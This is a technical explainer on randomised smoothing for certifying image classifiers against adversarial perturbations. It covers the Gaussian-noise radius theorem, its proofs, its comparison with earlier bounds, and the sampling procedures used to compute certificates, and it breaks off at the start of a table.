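# Randomised smoothing: certifying classifiers by sampling, and combining certified with more accurate networks

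## What does it mean to certify a classifier?

Randomised smoothing is a method for making a machine-learning classifier's predictions provably stable. It runs an ordinary classifier on many copies of an input, each with different random noise, and returns the class predicted most often. The share of copies assigned to that class determines a distance, and no change to the input smaller than that distance can alter the result, even if someone designs the change to do so. Researchers developed the method in 2018 and 2019, mainly for image classifiers.

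### Adversarial perturbations and their size

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. Since 2013 researchers have known that a tiny, deliberately computed change to those numbers can make an otherwise accurate neural network return a wrong class. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) reproduces two standard examples. Noise too faint for a person to notice makes a network classify a panda as a gibbon. When a few stickers partly cover a stop sign, people can still read it easily, but deep networks can misclassify it. Formally, x′ is an adversarial example for a classifier f at the input x if x′ lies within some small distance of x and f(x′) ≠ f(x). The difference x′ − x is the adversarial perturbation.

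A threat model describes what the attacker knows and may do. Work on certification usually assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the network's architecture and all its parameters. (A black-box attacker sees only the outputs.) Only the size of the perturbation limits the attacker, so which perturbations are allowed depends on how we measure size.

There are four common measures of a perturbation's size. The ℓ0 size is the number of values it changes, the ℓ1 size is the sum of the absolute changes, the ℓ2 size is the Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and the ℓ∞ size is the largest absolute change. If an attacker raises one pixel value by 3 and another by 4, the perturbation has ℓ0 size 2, ℓ1 size 7, ℓ2 size 5 and ℓ∞ size 4. The measures suit different attacks. A sticker changes a few pixels a lot, so it is small in ℓ0, while a change of lighting shifts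 nearly every pixel a little, so it is small in ℓ∞. All the perturbations up to a given size form a "ball" around the input, which for an input of two numbers is a diamond in ℓ1, a circle in ℓ2 and a square in ℓ∞.

Randomised smoothing with Gaussian noise gives guarantees in ℓ2, where sizes are hard to picture. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives a sense of scale for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. A perturbation of ℓ2 size 1.0 could change one pixel by 255, ten pixels by 80, a hundred by 25, or a thousand by 8. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, so 1.0 corresponds to the full 255 steps of an ordinary image file, and a change spread evenly over k values comes to 255/√k steps in each. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values, so a perturbation of the same size spread over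 all of them changes each by about two thirds of a step, which nobody would see.

### Defences that have survived, and defences with proofs

The obvious defence is adversarial training, which involves attacking the network as it learns and adding the resulting adversarial examples, correctly labelled, to the training data. This defence is empirical, meaning that the evidence for it is that known attacks fail. Cohen and colleagues point out that even if a particular attack finds no adversarial example for a given prediction, one may still exist.

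Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, list several empirical defences that other researchers broke, sometimes within months of publication. One group had argued that adversarial examples would hardly matter in the physical world, because the slightest camera movement rotates and rescales the picture. Another group then built attacks that withstand these changes. In 2018, adversarial training was the main defence that had not been broken. Its theory requires the worst possible perturbation at every training step, but for networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, finding that perturbation is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. In practice, the training uses whatever perturbation the attack finds.

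A certified defence comes with a proof, for a given input, that no perturbation up to a given size changes the prediction. The proof covers all attacks up to that size, including ones nobody has invented yet. In their survey *SoK*, Li, Xie and Li (2020) describe attacks and certificates as approaching the same quantity from two sides. A successful attack gives an upper limit on the classifier's robustness at that input, and a certificate gives a lower limit.

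Certificates are also useful for inputs that an attacker has already altered. If a system certifies its prediction for an altered input x′ to a distance greater than the size of the alteration, the clean original lies inside the certified ball around x′, so the system would have given it the same class.

### Proofs about the network itself

The direct way to certify a prediction is to analyse the network. For each rival class, one looks for the predicted class's smallest lead in score anywhere in the ball. If that lead is positive for every rival, the prediction cannot change within the ball. These methods are deterministic, meaning that their certificates hold with certainty.

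Some certification methods solve the problem exactly by translating the network into a logical formula or an integer program. An exact solver determines whether any allowed perturbation changes the classifier's prediction, but the problem is NP-complete, and the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of units in the network. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that exact methods had not scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 activations, and that they worked at that size only when training had restricted what the network could express.

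Bound propagation gives up exactness for speed. It starts from the ball of allowed inputs and, at each layer of the network, computes a simple shape that contains every set of activations the perturbed input could produce. The method never certifies anything false. But each shape also includes activations that no allowed input can produce, and this excess tends to grow from layer to layer until the output bounds are too loose to certify even a robust prediction. Li and colleagues report that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the radius that an exact method would. A network can be trained to keep its bounds tight, but this can constrain it heavily. Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing with one such training method, whose inventors had found that the constraints typically made many of the network's weights exactly zero.

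These verifiers have improved a lot since 2019, though the networks they handle remain fairly small. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call neural network verification "an open problem". The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with a search that splits the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. The competition's classifiers for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, two collections of small pictures, have between 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters. The competition also includes one much larger image classifier, VGG16, which has 138 million parameters and 18 test cases.

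A third deterministic approach limits how fast the network's output can change. A function has Lipschitz constant K if its output never moves by more than K times the distance its input moves. If a two-class network decides by the sign of a single output f(x), its prediction is safe within a distance |f(x)|/K. With more classes, the safe distance depends on the top score's lead over the second-highest score, which *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) calls the margin. The certificate takes almost no computation once K is known, but it is hard to find a K small enough to be useful. The easy bound multiplies the constants of all the layers, and fifty layers with a constant of 1.2 each give a product of about 9,100, so an output of 1 would certify a distance of roughly 0.0001.

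The remedy is to build the network from orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths exactly and keep the product at 1. For years such networks took a lot of computation to train and worked poorly on ImageNet. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, found a way to train the matrices with less computation and scaled the approach to networks of one to two billion parameters. Their largest network classifies 41.0% of ImageNet test pictures correctly, and 22.4% correctly with a certificate at ℓ2 radius 1, up from 18.8% and 14.2% for the earlier Lipschitz network in their comparison at that radius. Cohen and colleagues had already reached 57% and 37% in 2019 by smoothing a far smaller network. That gap is large, though the comparison is a little unfair to the Lipschitz networks. Their certificates are certain and need no repeated sampling, whereas each smoothing certificate holds with 99.9%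 confidence and the smoothing figures come from a subsample of 500 test pictures.

### Certifying a vote

Smoothing avoids the analysis altogether by changing the classifier. Call the ordinary classifier f the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f gives most often when Gaussian noise disturbs the input:

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + η) = c) is largest, with η drawn from N(0, σ²I).

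The notation N(0, σ²I) means that each coordinate receives independent noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise level. The guarantee depends on the top-class probability p_A, which is the chance that f returns the winning class on a noisy copy, and on p_B, the same probability for the runner-up. At a fixed noise level, the further p_A is ahead of p_B, the larger the distance we can certify.

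Smoothing requires no knowledge of how f works internally, so f can have any architecture and any number of parameters, as long as one can run it many times. This is why smoothing reached ImageNet when the deterministic methods in Li and colleagues' survey had got no further than Tiny ImageNet. But nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so one estimates it by sampling, and the certificate has a failure probability α, usually 0.001 per input. A certification method is sound if it never certifies a false claim, which deterministic methods aim for, or if it does so with probability at most α, which smoothing offers.

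The guarantee applies only to g. The base classifier f is as fragile as before, so anyone who wants the protection has to use the vote, which takes extra computation.

### Five test inputs

The certified radius at an input is a distance within which the prediction provably does not change. It is generally smaller than the true distance to the nearest input with a different prediction, which Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020) call the robust radius in *MACER*. They note that computing the robust radius of a deep network is very difficult. The problem is provably NP-hard for ℓ1, and they think it is very likely NP-hard for ℓ2 too.

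A made-up test set of five pictures can illustrate how researchers turn radii into scores. On the fifth picture, the smoothed classifier abstains (returns no class) because it sampled too few noisy copies to establish which class wins the vote.

| Picture | Correct class | Returned class | Certified radius | Counted in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | cat | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | dog | dog | 0.6 | 0.6 |
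| 3 | ship | ship | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | truck | car | 0.9 | 0 |
| 5 | frog | none | none | 0 |

Natural accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the classifier gets right, here three out of five, or 60%. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share that it gets right with a certified radius of at least r. At r = 0.5, pictures 1 and 2 qualify, so certified accuracy is 40%. At r = 1.0, only picture 1 qualifies, so it is 20%. Leaving aside the small failure probability, no attack within radius r can reduce accuracy on this test set below the certified accuracy at that radius.

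The average certified radius (ACR) is the mean certified radius over the test set, counting inputs the classifier gets wrong or abstains on as zero. In the example, it is (1.2 + 0.6 + 0.2 + 0 + 0)/5 = 0.4. Zhai and colleagues observe that ACR equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. Here, certified accuracy is 60% up to radius 0.2, 40% from there to 0.6, and 20% from there to 1.2, so the area is 0.12 + 0.16 + 0.12 = 0.4.

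Picture 4 shows a truck that the classifier calls a car. This wrong prediction still has a valid certificate, with a larger radius than two of the correct predictions. A certificate guarantees that the prediction is constant near the input, but it cannot guarantee that the prediction is correct, because the procedure that computes it never uses the correct label. Lecuyer and colleagues measured how often certified predictions were correct on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Of the predictions that their system certified to a radius of at least 0.05, 93.9% were right, so about one in sixteen was wrong.

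The extreme case is a classifier that returns "cat" for every input, so no perturbation can change its answer. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, prove that with enough samples such a classifier can reach an arbitrarily large ACR, which is one of several reasons they give for abandoning the measure. With ten equally common classes, however, its certified accuracy would be only 10% at every radius, because it classifies only the cats correctly.

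### Where the method came from

Several groups had tried adding noise to a classifier's inputs as a defence, but without proofs. The first guarantee came from differential privacy, a standard for computations on databases. A randomised computation satisfies it if altering one record barely changes the probabilities of the possible outputs. Lecuyer and colleagues noticed that one can treat a picture as the database and its pixels as the records. If a classifier is differentially private in this sense, small changes to the pixels barely change its output probabilities, which is what robustness requires.

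Their argument is simplest with Laplace noise. They add enough noise and average each class's score over many draws. The privacy property then ensures that no perturbation up to the chosen size can change any class's average score by more than a factor of e^ε, where ε is the privacy parameter. At worst, an attacker can divide the top score by e^ε and multiply the runner-up's by e^ε, so the prediction is safe if the top score is more than e^(2ε) times the runner-up's. With ε = 0.5 that ratio is about 2.7, so average scores of 0.7 and 0.2 would pass, but 0.5 and 0.3 would not. Gaussian noise, which they used for ℓ2, adds a small correction term.

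They named the system PixelDP and produced the first certified results on ImageNet with it. They put a small noisy network in front of an existing classifier, Inception-v3, which lowered its accuracy on unmodified pictures from 77.5% to 68.3%. The certified accuracy was 59% for ℓ2 perturbations smaller than 0.09, equivalent to changing one pixel by about 23 steps. Under a strong attack of size 0.5, the same network classified more than 60% of pictures correctly, while the undefended one fell to 11%. This suggests that the proof greatly understated the network's robustness, although a failed attack is weak evidence, for the reasons above.

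In *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2018) replaced the privacy argument with one based on the Rényi divergence, an information-theoretic measure of how different two probability distributions are. The winning class can change only if the distribution of votes changes by at least a certain divergence, which depends on how far that class is ahead. Under Gaussian noise, a small shift of the input produces only a small divergence. Comparing the two gives a larger radius than Lecuyer and colleagues had obtained.

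Both guarantees were still loose, because the smoothed classifier was always more robust than the proof could show. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues proved a tight guarantee, meaning that nobody can certify a larger ℓ2 radius from the base classifier's vote shares alone. They also gave the method its present name, since their proof no longer involved differential privacy. Their ImageNet classifier reached 49% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, more than five times the radius of the PixelDP result, although the networks and the noise also differed.

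## Why does Gaussian noise guarantee a radius?

The smoothed classifier classifies a picture x using only noisy copies of it. If an attacker shifts x by a perturbation δ that is short compared with the noise, noisy copies of x + δ are statistically much like noisy copies of x, so the base classifier's votes on them cannot differ much. Cohen and colleagues worked out exactly how long δ can be before the winning class might change.

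### The formula

The result uses Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the function Φ, where Φ(a) is the probability that a normal random variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below a. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability back into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ(1) is about 0.841, so Φ⁻¹(0.841) is about 1. Φ⁻¹ is zero at a probability of ½, negative below ½, and grows without limit as the probability approaches 1. By symmetry, Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p).

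Suppose that the base classifier f returns class A on noisy copies of x with probability p_A, and that no other class has a probability above p_B. Theorem 1 of Cohen and colleagues is that the smoothed classifier g returns A at x + δ for every perturbation δ with an ℓ2 length below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The theorem still holds if we replace p_A with a lower bound and p_B with an upper bound. This matters because in practice we can only estimate them by sampling. The theorem assumes nothing else about f, which may itself be random.

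With only two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A, and the formula shortens to

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The short form is also valid with more classes. The runner-up can never have more than 1 − p_A of the votes, so treating all the rivals as a single class can only make the radius smaller. It does require p_A to be above ½. At a noise level of σ = 0.5 it gives these radii:

| Top-class probability p_A | Φ⁻¹(p_A) | Certified radius at σ = 0.5 |
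|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.842 | 0.42 |
| 0.99 | 2.326 | 1.16 |
| 0.999 | 3.090 | 1.55 |

Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 removes nine tenths of the remaining wrong votes but adds only 0.38 to the radius. The radius becomes infinite only at p_A = 1. Gaussian noise can move a picture anywhere in the input space, so p_A = 1 means that f returns A almost everywhere.

Knowing p_B can give a much larger radius. If p_A is 0.8 and no rival has more than 0.05 of the votes, the short formula still gives 0.42, but the full one gives 0.25 × (0.842 + 1.645) = 0.62. The full formula can even certify a class that has less than half the votes. With p_A = 0.4 and p_B = 0.1, it gives a radius of 0.26, while the short formula certifies nothing.

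Researchers disagree somewhat about how often this happens. Cohen and colleagues observed that the votes that don't go to the winner usually go to a single runner-up. The two formulas nearly agree in that case, and they used the short one in their experiments. In *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) argue for the full formula, especially at high noise levels, where the votes spread over more classes.

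### Finding the worst base classifier

The proof is easiest with two classes, A and B. Suppose f returns A on a share p_A > ½ of the noisy copies of x. Under a fixed perturbation δ, the smoothed classifier still returns A if f returns A on more than half of the noisy copies of x + δ. Since we know only p_A about f, we have to consider the worst case, which is the base classifier that returns A least often around x + δ among all those that return A with probability p_A around x.

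For this purpose, we can treat a base classifier as the region of input space that it assigns to A. Let q₀(z) and q₁(z) be the densities at z of noisy copies of x and x + δ, respectively. The region must have probability p_A under q₀, and the worst such region has the least possible probability under q₁.

Among all regions with probability p_A under q₀, the one with the smallest probability under q₁ consists of the points with the lowest ratio q₁(z)/q₀(z), added in increasing order until their total probability under q₀ reaches p_A. Any other region with the same probability under q₀ must include some points with a higher ratio in place of some with a lower one, and swapping them back would lower its probability under q₁. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, published in 1933, which statisticians use to design the most powerful test for telling two distributions apart.

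For Gaussian noise the ratio is

q₁(z)/q₀(z) = exp[(2δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖²)/(2σ²)],

where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 length of δ. The point z enters only through the dot product δ·(z − x), which measures how far z lies from x in the direction of the attack. The cheapest points are therefore the ones furthest back, on the side that the attack is moving away from. So the worst region is everything behind a flat boundary at right angles to δ, which is called a half-space. In other words, the worst base classifier is a linear one.

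To find where the boundary lies, let s be the position of a noisy copy along the direction of the attack, measured from x. Gaussian noise has the same standard deviation in every direction, so s is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, however many pixels the picture has. If the boundary is at s = b, a share Φ(b/σ) of the noisy copies has s < b. This share must equal p_A, so b = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

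The attack moves the mean of s from 0 to ‖δ‖, while the boundary stays where it was. The share of noisy copies that the worst classifier still assigns to A is now

Φ((b − ‖δ‖)/σ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This is more than ½ if and only if Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ is positive, which gives the two-class formula, ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, a perturbation δ of length 0.5 can reduce the vote for A to 91% at worst, and one of length 1.0 can reduce it to 63%. At length 1.16 the worst case reaches 50% and the guarantee ends. The noise is the same in all directions, so the worst case depends only on the length of δ, which is why Gaussian smoothing gives guarantees in ℓ2.

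### Limiting how fast the vote can change

In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) derived the same radius differently, by working out how fast a vote share can change as the input moves.

Let h be any function that assigns each input a number between 0 and 1, and let ĥ(x) be its average over noisy copies of x. To describe a vote, set h(z) = 1 where f returns A and h(z) = 0 elsewhere. Then ĥ(x) is the probability p_A at x. Salman and colleagues proved that Φ⁻¹(ĥ(x)) has Lipschitz constant 1/σ (they took σ = 1, and the general case follows by rescaling):

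|Φ⁻¹(ĥ(x + δ)) − Φ⁻¹(ĥ(x))| ≤ ‖δ‖/σ.

If we measure vote shares in standard deviations instead of percentages, moving the input by a distance r changes each share by at most r/σ.

To see why, move x a tiny step in some direction u, where u has length 1. By differentiating the Gaussian density, one finds that ĥ changes at the rate

E[h(x + η)(u·η)]/σ²,

where η is the noise and E denotes the average over it. Each draw of the noise counts with weight u·η, which is positive if the draw points along u and negative if it points the other way. Suppose that the average of h around x is some fixed p. The rate is then largest if h equals 1 on the draws with the greatest weight and 0 on all the others, by the same swapping argument as before. So the extreme case is again a half-space.

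For that half-space the rate is φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the standard normal density, the derivative of Φ. A vote share near ½ can therefore change at a rate of up to 0.40/σ per unit of distance, but at p = 0.99 the limit is only 0.027/σ. The function Φ⁻¹ stretches the scale near 0 and 1 by just enough to cancel this difference, because its slope at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). By the chain rule, Φ⁻¹(p) therefore changes at a rate of at most 1/σ, whatever the value of p.

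The formula for many classes now takes two lines. Suppose that the attacker moves the input by a distance r. On the stretched scale, the winner's share falls to Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ at worst, and the runner-up's rises to Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ at most. The winner is sure to stay ahead as long as

Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ > Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ,

and solving for r gives r < (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). Every other rival starts from a lower share than the runner-up, so none of them can overtake the winner sooner.

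The stretching can make the certified radius much larger. Salman and colleagues also proved a simpler bound on the slope of ĥ itself, √(2/π)/σ or about 0.80/σ. With that bound alone, the certified radius could never exceed 0.63σ, even for a unanimous vote. The calculation above improves the constant to 0.40/σ, which doubles the limit to 1.25σ, but the full formula gives 3.09σ for p_A = 0.999 and p_B = 0.001. An ordinary Lipschitz bound gives a smaller radius because it applies the steepest slope everywhere, including where the vote is nearly unanimous and ĥ is almost flat.

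Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) independently published the Lipschitz property in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*. Their proof starts from the half-space result. If h takes values between 0 and 1, one can treat h(z) as the probability that a biased coin lands heads. The coin is then a random classifier with two classes, heads and tails, and its average vote for heads is ĥ. The half-space argument also covers random classifiers, so it applies directly to the coin.

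This means that h can be a network's confidence score instead of a vote, or any other quantity with known limits once we rescale it to run from 0 to 1. Levine and colleagues applied this property to saliency maps, which score each pixel by how much it contributed to a classification. These scores do not add up to 1 as vote shares do, but the property holds for each of them separately. For example, if a pixel has a smoothed score of 0.8, then after any perturbation of length up to σ/4 it provably still outranks every pixel whose smoothed score was below Φ(0.842 − 0.5) = 0.63.

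### Why the votes alone cannot certify more

Cohen and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that no radius larger than R can be certified from p_A and p_B alone. For every perturbation δ longer than R, they construct a base classifier that has the same vote shares at x but whose smoothed version fails to return A at x + δ.

The construction uses two half-spaces. With positions again measured from x along the direction of δ, the classifier returns A below σΦ⁻¹(p_A) and B above σΦ⁻¹(1 − p_B). These regions do not overlap, because p_A + p_B is at most 1. Any strip between them is divided among the remaining classes so that none gets more than p_B of the votes.

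Around x, this classifier produces the required vote shares. As the input moves along δ, the share for A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ) and the share for B rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). These are the worst values that the Lipschitz property allows, and both occur at once. The two shares are equal when ‖δ‖ = R. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.8 and p_B = 0.05, the certified radius is 0.62, and at a distance of 0.7 class B leads by 40% to 29%.

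The votes at x are not enough to tell whether the real f is this classifier, so any method that used them to certify a larger radius would be wrong for at least one classifier consistent with them. Such a counterexample exists for every δ outside the ball of radius R, so the ball is exactly the set of perturbations for which the votes can guarantee the prediction.

Whether a radius is tight therefore depends on what is known about f. The short formula is tight when only p_A is known, and the full formula gives a larger radius because it also uses p_B. Certifying a still larger radius requires other facts about f, such as its votes under a different kind of noise or a bound on its Lipschitz constant.

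### Where the radius is exact and where it falls short

For a linear classifier with two classes, the certified radius equals the true radius, which is the distance from x to the decision boundary. The classifier decides by the sign of w·x + b, where w is a vector of weights and b is a number, so this distance is |w·x + b|/‖w‖. Smoothing does not change the classifier's predictions. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so a noisy copy of x falls on the same side of the boundary as x more than half the time.

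To compute p_A, note that only the noise at right angles to the boundary matters, and that it has standard deviation σ. The probability of staying on the same side is therefore

p_A = Φ(|w·x + b|/(σ‖w‖)).

Put this into R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), and σ cancels, leaving |w·x + b|/‖w‖, which is the distance to the boundary.

For example, if w = (3, 4), b = −5 and the input is (3, 4), then w·x + b = 20 and ‖w‖ = 5, so the boundary is 4 units away. With σ = 2, the vote is Φ(2), or 97.7%, and the radius is 2 × 2 = 4. With σ = 4, the vote drops to Φ(1), or 84.1%, but the radius is still 4 × 1 = 4. For a linear classifier, the radius doesn't depend on σ, because multiplying σ by any factor divides Φ⁻¹ of the vote by the same factor.

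For nonlinear base classifiers such as neural networks, the certified radius can be far smaller than the true radius. Cohen and colleagues give an example with a single input value and σ = 1. The base classifier returns class 2 on the interval from −t to t and class 1 everywhere else. With t = 0.613, 54% of the noisy copies of the input 0 land outside the interval, so the smoothed classifier returns class 1 there with a certified radius of Φ⁻¹(0.54) = 0.1. Moving away from 0 in either direction only increases class 1's share, so the smoothed classifier returns class 1 for every input and the true radius is infinite. Adjusting t can make the certified radius arbitrarily small.

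*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) measures this shortfall by comparing the vote share that a certificate can guarantee after an attack of a given size with the true worst-case share, which it calls the perfect certificate. In the example above, the vote at zero alone guarantees class 1 only Φ(0.1 − 0.5) = 34% of the votes after an attack of length 0.5. Its share never actually drops below 54%, so the certificate underestimates it by 20 percentage points.

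This is consistent with Theorem 2. The half-space classifier that also gives class 1 a 54% vote at zero does fail just beyond 0.1, and we cannot tell it apart from the interval classifier using only the votes at zero. For a real network, how far the certified radius falls short of the true radius depends on how close to flat the decision boundary is near the input.

### How the earlier bounds compare

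The two guarantees from 2018 use the same vote shares and the same noise, so we can compare them directly. Cohen and colleagues rewrote both in their own notation. The table gives the certified radius for two pairs of vote shares, as a multiple of σ. I computed these values from the formulas.

| Guarantee | p_A = 0.8, p_B = 0.2 | p_A = 0.99, p_B = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Lecuyer and colleagues | 0.24σ | 0.55σ |
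| Li and colleagues | 0.67σ | 1.91σ |
| Cohen and colleagues | 0.84σ | 2.33σ |

At σ = 0.5 and an 80% vote, these are radii of 0.12, 0.34 and 0.42 for the same classifier and the same picture.

For Gaussian noise, the privacy argument of Lecuyer and colleagues needs two parameters, the privacy parameter ε and a small correction γ. An attack can reduce the winner's vote share from p_A to no less than (p_A − γ)/e^ε, and it can raise the runner-up's to no more than e^ε p_B + γ. The prediction is therefore safe if

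p_A > e^(2ε) p_B + γ(1 + e^ε), with γ = 1.25 exp(−σ²ε²/(2‖δ‖²)).

We can choose the ε that gives the largest radius, and for the 80% vote that ε is about 0.6. But the theorem behind the formula for γ requires ε to be at most 1, so the radius can never exceed 0.57σ, even if every vote goes to the same class. This is why the first row of the table gains much less from a 99% vote than the other two rows do.

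Li and colleagues have no such ceiling. The Rényi divergence comes in different orders t, and between two Gaussian clouds a distance ‖δ‖ apart it equals t‖δ‖²/(2σ²). The winner cannot change as long as this stays below

−log(1 − p_A − p_B + 2M), with M = [½(p_A^(1−t) + p_B^(1−t))]^(1/(1−t)).

Here M is a kind of average of the two vote shares, and we again choose the order that gives the largest radius. For the 80% vote, the best order is about 1.5.

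Both methods give looser guarantees than the half-space argument, which works with the two Gaussians directly. They reduce the difference between the Gaussians to either the pair ε and γ or a single divergence, so their guarantees must hold for every pair of distributions consistent with those values, including many that no shift of a Gaussian could produce.

It would be natural to conclude that differential privacy was the wrong tool, but Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, showed that it can produce the tight radius too. They used a newer definition called f-differential privacy (the f has nothing to do with the base classifier), which describes privacy by how well any statistical test could tell two inputs apart. Imagine a test that receives one noisy picture and must decide whether the original was x or x + δ. If it raises a false alarm on a share a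 of the noisy copies of x, it must miss at least a share

T(a) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) − ‖δ‖/σ)

of the noisy copies of x + δ. A base classifier can serve as such a test if we read class A as "no attack". Its false alarm rate is then 1 − p_A, and T(1 − p_A) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which is the worst-case vote share from the half-space argument. Treating the runner-up in the same way gives a highest possible share of 1 − T(p_B) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ), and requiring the winner to stay ahead leads back to R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). The loose radius of 2018 therefore came from describing the noise with only ε and γ, whereas f-differential privacy keeps the whole curve T.

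## How is the radius computed by sampling?

In practice we can only estimate the top-class probability p_A by counting the base classifier's votes on a finite number of noisy copies of the input. The observed share of votes is too high about as often as it is too low, so a radius computed from it would often be too large. A sound certificate needs a lower bound that rarely exceeds the true p_A. Cohen and colleagues wrote two procedures that have become standard. CERTIFY returns a class and a certified radius, while PREDICT returns only a class and needs far fewer samples.

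### CERTIFY

The procedure takes an input x, a noise level σ and a failure probability α, and has four steps:

1. Run the base classifier f on n₀ noisy copies of x, usually 100, and take the class with the most votes as a guess. Call it A.
2. Run f on n fresh noisy copies, usually 100,000, and count the votes for A. Call the count k.
3. From k and n, compute a number L that lies below the true p_A with probability at least 1 − α.
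4. If L is above ½, return A with the radius σΦ⁻¹(L). Otherwise abstain.

Step 3 uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which two statisticians published in 1934. L is the vote share at which a count of k or more out of n would have probability exactly α. If the true share were below L, a count as high as k would be even less likely than that. The bound can therefore be wrong only when the count falls among the luckiest outcomes, which together have probability at most α. This holds for every n, without any approximation. When n is large and the vote is not nearly unanimous, L is close to

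p̂ − z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n),

where p̂ = k/n is the observed share and z is 3.09 for α = 0.001.

Suppose σ = 0.5, α = 0.001, and f gives A 99,000 of the 100,000 votes. The observed share is 0.99, and the square root in the approximation is 0.000315, so L should be about 0.9890. The exact Clopper–Pearson value is 0.98899. Since Φ⁻¹(0.98899) = 2.290, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.290 = 1.145. If we knew p_A was exactly 0.99, the radius would be 1.163, so the uncertainty from sampling reduces the radius by less than 2% here.

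With 100,000 samples, L rises above ½ only when A has about 50,490 votes or more. CERTIFY therefore usually abstains on a picture where A's true share is 50.3%, although enough extra samples would bring L above ½. CERTIFY also abstains when the winning class has less than half of the votes, and more samples do not help there because the procedure uses the short radius formula. Deliberately rejecting doubtful inputs is a separate design choice, covered in a later section.

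### Why the guess needs its own samples

The Clopper–Pearson guarantee assumes that we chose the class before looking at the votes we count. If we choose the class with the most votes and count its votes on the same samples, we favour whichever class got extra votes by chance.

Suppose a base classifier splits its votes exactly evenly between two classes. Each class has about a 0.1% chance of a count high enough to push its bound above ½. If we fix the class in advance, the chance of a false bound is about 0.1%. If we use the same samples to choose the class that is ahead, a high count for either class produces a false bound, so the chance is about 0.2%. An even split is the worst case, so reusing the samples can at most double the failure probability, but the stated α would still be too low.

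Because step 2 uses fresh samples, a bad guess in step 1 does not affect soundness. If the guessed class has a small share of the votes, its count on the fresh samples will be low, L will fall below ½, and CERTIFY will abstain. This is why n₀ can be as small as 100. Cohen and colleagues observed that most votes usually go to one class, so a short first round nearly always finds it.

### PREDICT

A user who only wants the class needs to know which class is ahead, but does not need an accurate estimate of p_A. PREDICT runs f on n noisy copies of the input, takes the two highest counts, n_A and n_B, and ignores the other votes. It then tests whether a fair coin tossed n_A + n_B times could plausibly have split so unevenly. If the two-sided p-value is at most α, PREDICT returns the leading class. Otherwise it abstains.

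For example, suppose n = 100 and α = 0.001. If the top two classes have counts of 62 and 28, the p-value is about 0.0005, so PREDICT returns the leader. If the counts are 60 and 30, the p-value is about 0.002, so it abstains. PREDICT can choose the leader and test it on the same samples because its two-sided test also counts the outcomes in which the other class is ahead by as much. Reusing the samples this way in CERTIFY would be a mistake. Hung and Fithian's 2019 theorem extends the argument for PREDICT to any number of classes, and implies that PREDICT returns a class other than g(x) with probability at most α.

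Cohen and colleagues ran PREDICT on ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001:

| Samples n | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

A prediction took 0.15 seconds with 100 samples and 15 seconds with 10,000. The extra samples turned most abstentions into answers, but most of those answers were wrong because the smoothed classifier itself was wrong on those pictures. So a user loses little accuracy by stopping at 100 samples.

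### The ceiling on the radius

Suppose that f returns A on every one of the n samples. The true p_A may be 1, but n samples cannot prove that. If the true share is p, all n votes go to A with probability pⁿ. Setting pⁿ = α gives L = α^(1/n), so no radius from CERTIFY can exceed

σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

The table gives this ceiling for α = 0.001. The last column shows the radius at σ = 0.5 when 99% of the samples vote for A. With unlimited samples, this radius would be 1.163.

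| Samples n | Ceiling | Ceiling at σ = 0.5 | Radius at σ = 0.5 with 99% of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
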